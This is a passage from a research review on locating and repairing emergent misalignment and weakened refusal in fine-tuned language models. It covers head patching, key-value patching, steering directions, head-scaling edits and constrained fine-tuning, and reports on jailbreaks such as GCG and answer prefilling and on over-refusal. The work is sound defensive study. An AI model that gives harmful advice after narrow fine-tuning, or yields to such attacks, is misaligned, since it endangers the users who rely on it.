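The author reports a rank correlation of −0.167 between how much a unit's weights changed and how much the unit affected behaviour, and takes this as a sign that fine-tuning created no new mechanism. Which modules the adapter changed affects this conclusion. If it changed only MLPs, the negative correlation could simply mean that the heads matter more for the behaviour than the MLPs do.

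Restoring heads can repair damage that began in an MLP. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the MLP of layer 10, which now adds a harmful signal at every prompt token. Heads in layers 12 to 19 copy this signal to the last position, where the model writes its answer. The signal lowers the safe answer's margin by 6 in total, with 5 coming through those heads and 1 directly from the MLP's output at the last position.

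Pasting in the heads' original outputs removes the 5, although the heads' weights never changed, and leaves the 1. The patch could not undo any damage in an MLP after layer 19. Running each head with its original weights on its input from the fine-tuned model, as described earlier, would show how much of the 17 heads' effect comes from their input, but the author didn't run that test.

### A score that collapsed while the answers stayed safe

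The post opens with the claim that copying heads can make the bad model safe but that the reverse is not true. The author tested the reverse by adding a direction to the original model instead of copying heads. This direction was the difference between the two models' average residual streams on medical prompts, added at layer 15 and scaled to half the length of the stream. The control was a random direction of the same length.

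| Model | Multiple-choice margin | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

In the written answers, the direction differed from a random direction by only one unsafe answer out of 15. The margin suggests that the direction installed the harmful behaviour, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a margin near zero means that the model no longer preferred either answer, not that it preferred the unsafe one. The direction may have interfered with how the model chooses between two given options without changing much about the advice it writes.

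The margin was unreliable in the repair experiments too. It was slightly higher with the cautious system prompt than with the three worked examples, although the model gave more than twice as many safe answers with the examples. A heatmap coloured by the margin can still help to choose candidate heads, as it did here, but its brightness doesn't reliably predict how much the generated text will improve.

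The failed installation does not show that misalignment is impossible to install. The forum author did not paste the 17 fine-tuned heads into the original model, and says that success there would change their mind. Other researchers have installed misalignment using directions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that a "misaligned persona" feature controls emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept only features that made the original model more misaligned when added and the fine-tuned model less misaligned when pushed the other way. The forum author may have used a less suitable direction.

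The author suspects that the asymmetry comes from LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, so the safe behaviour is overridden but can still be restored. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeating the experiment on a fully fine-tuned model.

### Which tokens carry it

If heads pass the harm along, they must read it from somewhere, and they can read earlier tokens only through those tokens' keys and values. Loos and Eberle exchanged these keys and values between original and fine-tuned models in three ways: for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, and for both the prompt and the answer as the model generated it.

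After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's keys and values throughout, the rate was 4.8%, or two thirds of the full effect. Misalignment mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original model's keys and values. These rates are lower than Haseeb and Tahir's partly because an answer counted as misaligned only if the judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for "evil". The two-thirds figure is rough because so few answers were misaligned.

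To see which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle patched the first $k$ tokens, increased $k$ one token at a time, and compared the model's predictions with those of both unpatched models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_O(k)}{D_O(k) + D_F(k)}$$

$D_O$ and $D_F$ are the average KL divergences of the patched model's predictions from those of the original and the fine-tuned model. If $D_O$ is 0.3 and $D_F$ is 0.1, the score is 0.75, so the patched model is closer to the fine-tuned one.

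The score rose in a few jumps. For the financial and sports models built on Qwen2.5-7B, it rose early, at chat-template tokens and at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. The user's question added little. The template tokens between the question and the answer then added another large shift, especially the last token. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has no default system prompt, almost the whole shift came from the nine template tokens just before the answer. These curves compare predicted tokens, so they don't directly show whether the model would write harmful advice, but they broadly agree with the judged answers.

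The important tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can therefore store a behaviour at those positions, where later tokens will attend to it whatever the user asks. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose much the same explanation for how narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions. According to Loos and Eberle's summary of that work, restoring the original keys and values at all positions before the user's question was enough to make misaligned models behave well again.

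The last prompt token matters even by itself. In the Qwen models, giving the original model the fine-tuned keys and values for all the other prompt tokens did not make it misaligned, but the fine-tuned model lost its misalignment when it had to use the original keys and values for those tokens. Misalignment therefore needed both the fine-tuned keys and values and the fine-tuned weights from the last prompt token on, just as the dependent circuit needs both of its heads. Haseeb and Tahir's map measures the residual stream at this last token, which was a good choice if that token carries much of the behaviour. A map that also patched only there would miss heads that act on the system prompt.

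In a related experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, each under one system prompt. They then restored the original residual stream in one layer at a time. Behaviours that stayed tied to their system prompt depended more on the tokens of that prompt and the header of the user's turn. Those that spread to other system prompts depended more on the header that opens the assistant's turn. The patches had their largest effects in the middle layers. The experiment did not include emergent misalignment. Because emergent misalignment also spreads widely, it might depend on the assistant's header too, but spreading across system prompts is not the same as spreading across subjects.

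Full fine-tuning complicates this picture, though less clearly for misalignment than for other behaviours. Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned models on six of their tasks. The misaligned models gave harmful answers 5 to 8% of the time, but the original model did so at most 1% of the time when given their prompt keys and values. When the fully fine-tuned models were given the original model's prompt keys and values, at most 2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with none for LoRA. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with false claims, gives better evidence. With the original prompt keys and values, the fully fine-tuned models were still sycophantic in 45 to 80% of answers, compared with 9 to 24% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning used a comparatively high learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

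### Patching the whole stream

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's patching experiments give some idea of the depth at which the harm arises, but they patch the whole residual stream and so don't isolate single heads. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising misalignment features at layer 20. After two epochs, misalignment had returned despite the penalty, appearing in about 32% of answers.

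First they restored the original stream at all prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and let the model answer without further patches. Restoring early layers reduced misalignment more than restoring layer 20 or later. Some decline with depth is expected, because a late patch leaves the keys and values of all earlier layers unchanged, and heads in those layers can still pick up the damage. The success of the early patches is more informative, because the later layers still processed the prompt with their fine-tuned weights and evidently did not recreate all of the damage. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this weak evidence that the earlier layers are important.

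In the second experiment, they restored the residual stream after layer 20 at each token of the answer as the model wrote it. No answers were misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals. Like Guo and colleagues' final-layer patch, this patch cannot show which earlier layer or component caused the harm. But the twelve layers after it were still fine-tuned, and their changed weights were not enough to produce misaligned answers on their own, so a fault confined to the last few layers is unlikely in this model.

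The head experiments fit this account. Haseeb and Tahir's strongest heads are in layers 17 to 22 of 36, and the forum author's are in layers 12 to 19 of 28, roughly in the middle of their models. Heads there could carry the signal from altered prompt tokens to the answer before the late layers turn it into words. No one has yet traced that whole path in a single model.

### How far "a few heads" holds

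The claim that a few heads carry emergent misalignment holds fairly well for repair. Five heads are 0.9% of the heads in Qwen2.5-3B, and 17 are 2.2% of those in Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing the 17 heads closed about 89% of the gap in safe answers between the fine-tuned and the original model, and repairing the 14 units in Llama closed about 76%.

In the forum experiment, most units had almost no effect alone, and the author credits the result to a search that could combine units with weak effects. The same kind of search was much less effective on sycophancy in an ordinary chat model. Single heads or MLP slices in the tested layers changed the sycophancy rate by at most 3 percentage points, and removing the best group of twelve (nine heads and three MLP slices) lowered it only from 97% to 78%. Finding a compact repair for harmful advice therefore does not guarantee that one exists for another trait.

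The heads' outputs include damage from earlier layers, much of which seems to reach them through a few template tokens, so the harm can't be said to begin in the heads. In Haseeb and Tahir's models, at least one misaligned answer in ten remained after the repair. Still, emergent misalignment in these small LoRA models passes through a modest number of middle-layer heads, which makes them useful places to intervene.

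## How is a map used to choose where to intervene?

A head heatmap identifies candidate heads but doesn't show how to repair the model. A bright cell may mark a head that fine-tuning changed, one that only passes on earlier damage or, in a subtracted map, one that is still undamaged. Each case calls for a different repair, so the researcher needs a few more experiments to distinguish them before changing anything.

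### From the map to a candidate site

The first experiment is to patch the top-ranked heads together on harmful prompts not used in the ranking, and compare the result with patching matched random sets of heads. The model should write full answers at this stage, because a large gain in the refusal margin doesn't always change what the model writes. If the selected heads do no better than random ones, editing them is probably pointless.

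If they do better, the researcher restores the original weights of only those heads. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 60% of harmful requests. Patching in the original outputs of eight heads lowers this to 15%, but restoring their weights lowers it only to 50%. In that case, most of the damage reaches the heads from earlier layers. Patching the heads' outputs still works, but it requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, which roughly doubles the computation for every answer.

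The MLPs, including those after the last selected head, need the same tests because the best site may be among them. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthened selected parts of six chat models to make them resist attacks. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening two groups of heads raised the share of safe answers under one attack from 27% to 56%, while strengthening 1% of the MLP neurons raised it to 88%.

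| Result of the tests | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| A few heads bring back refusals, and restoring their weights is enough | Restore those weights, or protect them in the next training run |
| A few heads bring back refusals, but restoring their weights is not enough | Restore earlier MLPs, or correct the heads' outputs while the model runs |
| MLPs bring back refusals and heads do not | Restore the MLP weights |
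| No small group beats matched random sets | Retrain on safety examples, or constrain many layers at once |

The researcher then tries the repair at several sites, including some with dim cells, and measures what else each repair changes. The tests should cover general knowledge and the skill that the developer wanted to teach. They should also include harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because a model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything.

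### Why the brightest cell may be the wrong place to edit

The case for trying dim cells comes from a study of factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where patching locates a fact is also the best layer to edit to change that fact. They used GPT-J and 652 facts it knew, such as which country Paris is in.

They located each fact by adding noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They changed the fact with ROME, an editing method that rewrites one matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If location were a good guide to editing, ROME should have worked best on facts located in the layer it edited.

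The patching effect did not predict how well a ROME edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the patching effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures need care because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within those layers to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the patching effect added at most 3.2 percentage points.

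Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. The same could happen with refusal. If an altered head in layer 10 lowers the refusal margin by 2, an edit in layer 20 that raises it by 2 restores the refusal without changing the head. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the damage was at the edited site. Many studies edit the component their map identifies and treat success as confirmation, but Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well or better.

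Patching still helped with editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Likewise, a head map may be more useful for narrowing down the token positions and the rough range of layers than for choosing between individual heads. The study covers MLPs and short factual sentences in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for attention heads or for refusal.

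### Strengthening heads in the weights

One of the simplest edits multiplies the output of chosen components by a fixed factor. Chu and colleagues chose the components using 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. Detection heads are those whose attention from the last token shifts most towards the harmful word. Refusal heads are those whose outputs, averaged over the generated answer, point most strongly along a refusal direction. Safety neurons are MLP neurons chosen by the same criterion as the refusal heads. Chu and colleagues used attention and projection scores instead of indirect effects, but the same edit can be applied to heads chosen from a heatmap.

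The edit doubles the output projections of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, so each of these heads adds $2Wz$ to the residual stream instead of $Wz$. It also multiplies the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The edit requires no training and doesn't slow the model down. The table shows the percentage of safe answers under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of nonsense to each harmful request.

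| Model | No edit | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Both kinds of head | Safety neurons | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 97 | 92 | 99 | 96 | 97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 | 68 | 75 | 87 | 70 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 79 | 65 | 86 | 66 | 87 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 | 8 | 18 | 30 | 22 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 52 | 46 | 56 | 88 | 89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 91 | 88 | 93 | 91 | 100 |

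Every edit helped against this attack, but the best combination depends on the model and the attack. Under a second attack, Llama-3-8B gave 89% safe answers with edits to the two kinds of head, but 27% when the edits also included the neurons. The edits also did worse when Chu and colleagues optimised new nonsense strings against each edited model. Mistral then gave 62% safe answers and Guanaco 18%. Averaged over the six models, the edit still raised the share of safe answers from 43% to 71%.

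Doubling a head's output also doubles whatever it adds on harmless prompts. In the earlier example, head P adds almost as much to the refusal margin on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, so doubling it makes the model more likely to refuse almost anything. Head Q raises the margin on harmful prompts and lowers it on harmless ones, so doubling it widens the gap between the two margins. For choosing which heads to double, a map made with donor values from harmless prompts is therefore a better guide than one made by zeroing heads.

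The real edits made five of the six models refuse more harmless requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 28.0% in Qwen2.5 and from 31.6% to 48.3% in Mistral, for example. Only Llama-2, which already refused 69.4% of them, improved slightly. Mistral's increase seems too large to fit Chu and colleagues' description of the increases as modest. If a service using Mistral received 100 attacks with newly optimised strings and 500 of these harmless prompts, the edit would give 26 more safe answers to the attacks and wrongly refuse about 84 more harmless requests.

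General knowledge declined less: MMLU scores fell by 2.8 to 3.7 points in five models and hardly changed in Guanaco. Larger factors did much more damage. Tripling the detection heads while doubling the refusal heads lowered Qwen3's MMLU score from 72.6% to 43.5%. Quadrupling both kinds of head left Llama-3 with only 8% safe answers under GCG, far fewer than with no edit.

These experiments also suggest that patching may not predict where strengthening will help. Chu and colleagues copied the detection heads' outputs from harmless runs into harmful ones, which removed about 31% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution in both Qwen2.5 and Guanaco but only 0.7% in Llama-3. Yet doubling the detection heads raised the share of safe answers by 25 points in both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and by only 2 points in Guanaco. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and detection heads may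 also act through components other than the refusal heads.

Chu and colleagues edited the models as released, so their results don't show how well scaling repairs damage from later fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has reduced a head's contribution from 2.0 to 0.5, doubling it to 1.0 restores a third of the loss, and if the contribution has fallen to zero, doubling has no effect.

### Protecting shared heads during fine-tuning

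Preventing the damage may be easier than repairing it. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* tries to prevent it by protecting selected features in selected heads. The researchers found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many heads that support refusal also support false answers to factual questions. They identified such heads by disabling one head at a time and comparing how the log-probabilities of two prepared answers changed. For example, if disabling a head lowers the log-probability of a refusal by 3 and that of a harmful answer by 1, the head favours refusal by 2.

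This overlap may explain why steering the model towards true answers also made it more vulnerable to attacks. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the success rate of attacks rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. Training that suppresses a shared head to improve accuracy could weaken refusal in the same way.

Freezing the shared heads would protect refusal but might prevent useful learning. The researchers instead used a sparse autoencoder to separate the heads' outputs into features, and kept the features linked to refusal but not to false answers. At each training step, they removed the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the space spanned by these features:

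$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi(g)$$

Here $\Pi(g)$ is the projection of $g$ onto that space. If the only refusal feature lay along the first of two axes, a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions, once with harmless data only and once with 10% harmful examples added. The table compares their method with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and SAP, an existing defence based on safety probes. Accuracy is the average over seven tests.

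| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Accuracy, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.2% | 68.7% | 86.0% | 69.3% |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 76.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |
| SAP | 14.0% | 63.3% | 2.9% | 64.3% |
| Refusal features protected | 0.6% | 75.1% | 4.0% | 73.6% |

The paper reports that the method is about 19 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, but it uses an average of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the seven scores it lists average 68.7%. With that average, the gain is about 6 points. The method is one or two points less accurate than LoRA.

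With harmless data, the new method's safety advantage over LoRA is about a dozen answers out of 500. With harmful data the advantage is very large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method and SAP both used 200 additional harmful prompts during fine-tuning and plain LoRA did not. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right heads and how much from the extra prompts. Applying the same projection to features from a matched random set of heads, with the same 200 prompts, would help to separate the two effects.

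### Penalising a direction in chosen layers

Another way to constrain fine-tuning is to choose layers instead of heads. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematical, coding and general reasoning problems. None of the examples was harmful, but the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

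The layers were chosen by comparing how much fine-tuning changed the residual stream on harmful and on harmless prompts. The ratio of the two changes was highest in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model's 36 layers and layers 15 to 19 of the larger model's 28. A probe trained at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests remained about 98% accurate after fine-tuning. A second probe at each layer, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

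Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the signal for harm can remain when refusal fails. But their evidence comes only from probes, and the second probe failed at every layer, so the result gives no reason to prefer one layer to another.

Their training method penalises movement along a safety direction $\hat{s}_l$, which they computed from pairs of refusals and compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. For a chosen set of layers $M$, the loss is

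$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\Big[\big(h^{F}_l - h^{O}_l\big)\cdot \hat{s}_l\Big]^2$$

where $h^{F}_l$ and $h^{O}_l$ are the residual streams of the model in training and the original model, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Movement in other directions adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can still learn the new task.

In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the harmfulness rate from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the 3B model, the first penalty almost eliminated movement along the safety direction in layers 20 to 26, but the movement persisted in later layers and the model remained unsafe. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered the rate from 20.3% to 10.0%, the same as in the original model.

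The failure matters for anyone who plans to protect the brightest heads in a map, because training may produce the same harmful behaviour through unprotected components. They should therefore recompute the map after protected training. Covering more layers can also make safety worse, as it did in the 7B model when the penalty extended beyond the layers where harmful prompts changed more than harmless ones.

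Models fine-tuned with the penalty also scored lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than those fine-tuned without it. The score fell from 28.6% to 25.9% in the smaller model and from 35.7% to 31.3% in the larger one. Most of the harm had appeared in answers with long written reasoning, and in the 7B model the penalty worked by making such answers less common, which a developer fine-tuning the model to reason at length might not accept. Zhu and colleagues did not find the same combination of lower safety and preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, in a Gemma or a Ministral model, or in the 3B model after training on a different mathematics dataset.

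### Constraining every head

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, avoid choosing heads by applying a penalty to all of them. It uses the attention sink, a token with little relevant meaning, usually the first one, that receives a large share of a head's attention. A head's sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average attention weight that the other tokens give to this token. The researchers compute it for harmful requests followed by harmful answers, and again for harmful requests followed by refusals. They then add to the training loss

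$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max\big(0,\ \alpha_h^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_h^{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A head with sink values of 0.6 for harmful answers and 0.5 for refusals contributes 0.1 to the sum, while a head with the two values reversed contributes nothing.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 90% of them school mathematics and 10% harmful. Without a defence, 27.6% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. The penalty reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best of six other defences. Mathematical accuracy was 68.5% instead of 64.7%, and training took 0.24 hours instead of 0.19. The advantage was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where 8.2% of answers were unsafe, compared with 9.5% for the next best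 defence. Its accuracy was 5 points below that of the most accurate defence.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that heads with higher sink values on harmful answers are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. But when they raised the share of harmful training data from zero to a half under one existing defence, the number of such heads rose only from 553 to 580 out of 1,024. They also contradict themselves about the effect of disabling these heads, writing in one place that harm goes up and in another that it goes down. The penalty may work for a different reason, perhaps because it repeatedly exposes the model to the contrast between harmful answers and refusals.

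### Spreading refusal before fine-tuning

If a model depends on a few heads for refusal, a developer could try to remove that dependence before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* does this with a form of dropout. During safety training, the method sets each head's output to zero with a fixed probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected total the same. If refusal depended on one head and $p$ were 0.2, the model would lose its refusal in a fifth of the training passes. Training would therefore favour refusals that other heads can also produce.

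The paper reports that refusal became less concentrated. Harmfulness rose less when the researchers disabled the top heads, and the models resisted several jailbreak attacks better while remaining generally useful. This doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, which can change every head and MLP at once. Spreading refusal over more heads could also make later damage harder to repair, because restoring a small group of heads would no longer bring back most of the refusals.

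This method needs no map during training, since dropout applies to all heads. A map is useful for checking the result, but the heads it highlights depend on how researchers rank them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* ranks heads by the size of their projection onto the refusal direction. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts included two in layer 12 and two in layer 16. Zhou and colleagues' most important head in the same model was in layer 2. A developer who protected only the heads on one list could leave those on the other unprotected.

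Disabling heads also becomes a poor test of safety once too many are disabled. When the researchers disabled 200 heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, 46% of its answers to harmful requests began by saying that it wasn't sure what the user meant. A judge would probably count most of these answers as safe, even though the model was only confused.

### Does finding the heads pay for itself?

A map of one model takes about half an hour to compute, so most of the work is in confirming it and testing repairs. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how well simpler methods do. They can do very well at restoring refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero.

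Chu and colleagues compared their edit with methods that don't select heads, using 100 GCG prompts. In Llama-3-8B, adversarial training gave 100% safe answers and the edit gave 99%. Averaged over three models, SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt, gave 97% and the edit gave 98%. Adding a refusal direction to the residual stream gave 83%. Differences of one or two points are too small to matter here, so the edit's advantage over adversarial training and SmoothLLM is mainly that it takes less compute. It needs no training, and it avoids the six runs per prompt that SmoothLLM needs. The comparison doesn't include how often the other methods refuse harmless requests, which could change the ranking.

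Training on outputs alone can also reduce some kinds of fine-tuning damage. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned harmful behaviour under a particular system prompt. These models behaved well without the prompt but became misaligned again when it returned. The researchers trained them to give the same answers with the prompt as without it. This reduced misalignment under the prompt to nearly zero in three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and nobody had to locate the harmful behaviour inside the network.

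They compared such training on outputs with training that keeps internal values the same, including the attention patterns of all heads. Neither approach was best for every problem. Matching attention patterns worked very well against sycophancy, but it failed when an attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer, probably because this attack adds text only after the user's request. Each token attends only to earlier ones, so the tokens shared by the versions with and without the attack already have the same attention patterns, and training has almost nothing to correct. Training on outputs stopped these attacks completely in the two models tested.

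Two studies also suggest that location matters. Haseeb and Tahir found that intervening on their selected heads worked better than intervening on matched random sets, and Zhu and colleagues found that the same penalty succeeded or failed depending on which layers it covered. But these comparisons only test one intervention at different sites, and a developer also needs to know whether a well-placed repair works better than a few rounds of ordinary safety training.

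A fair test would start with one damaged model and give every method the same safety data. It would compare ordinary safety training with the same edit applied to the heads chosen from the map, to matched random sets of heads, and to all heads. For each, it would measure attack success, refusals of harmless requests, and performance on the fine-tuned task. None of the main experiments described here makes this full comparison. For now, a developer whose model refuses fewer harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning should probably try adding a few safety examples first, and use a head map if the refusals don't return or the model begins to refuse too many harmless requests.
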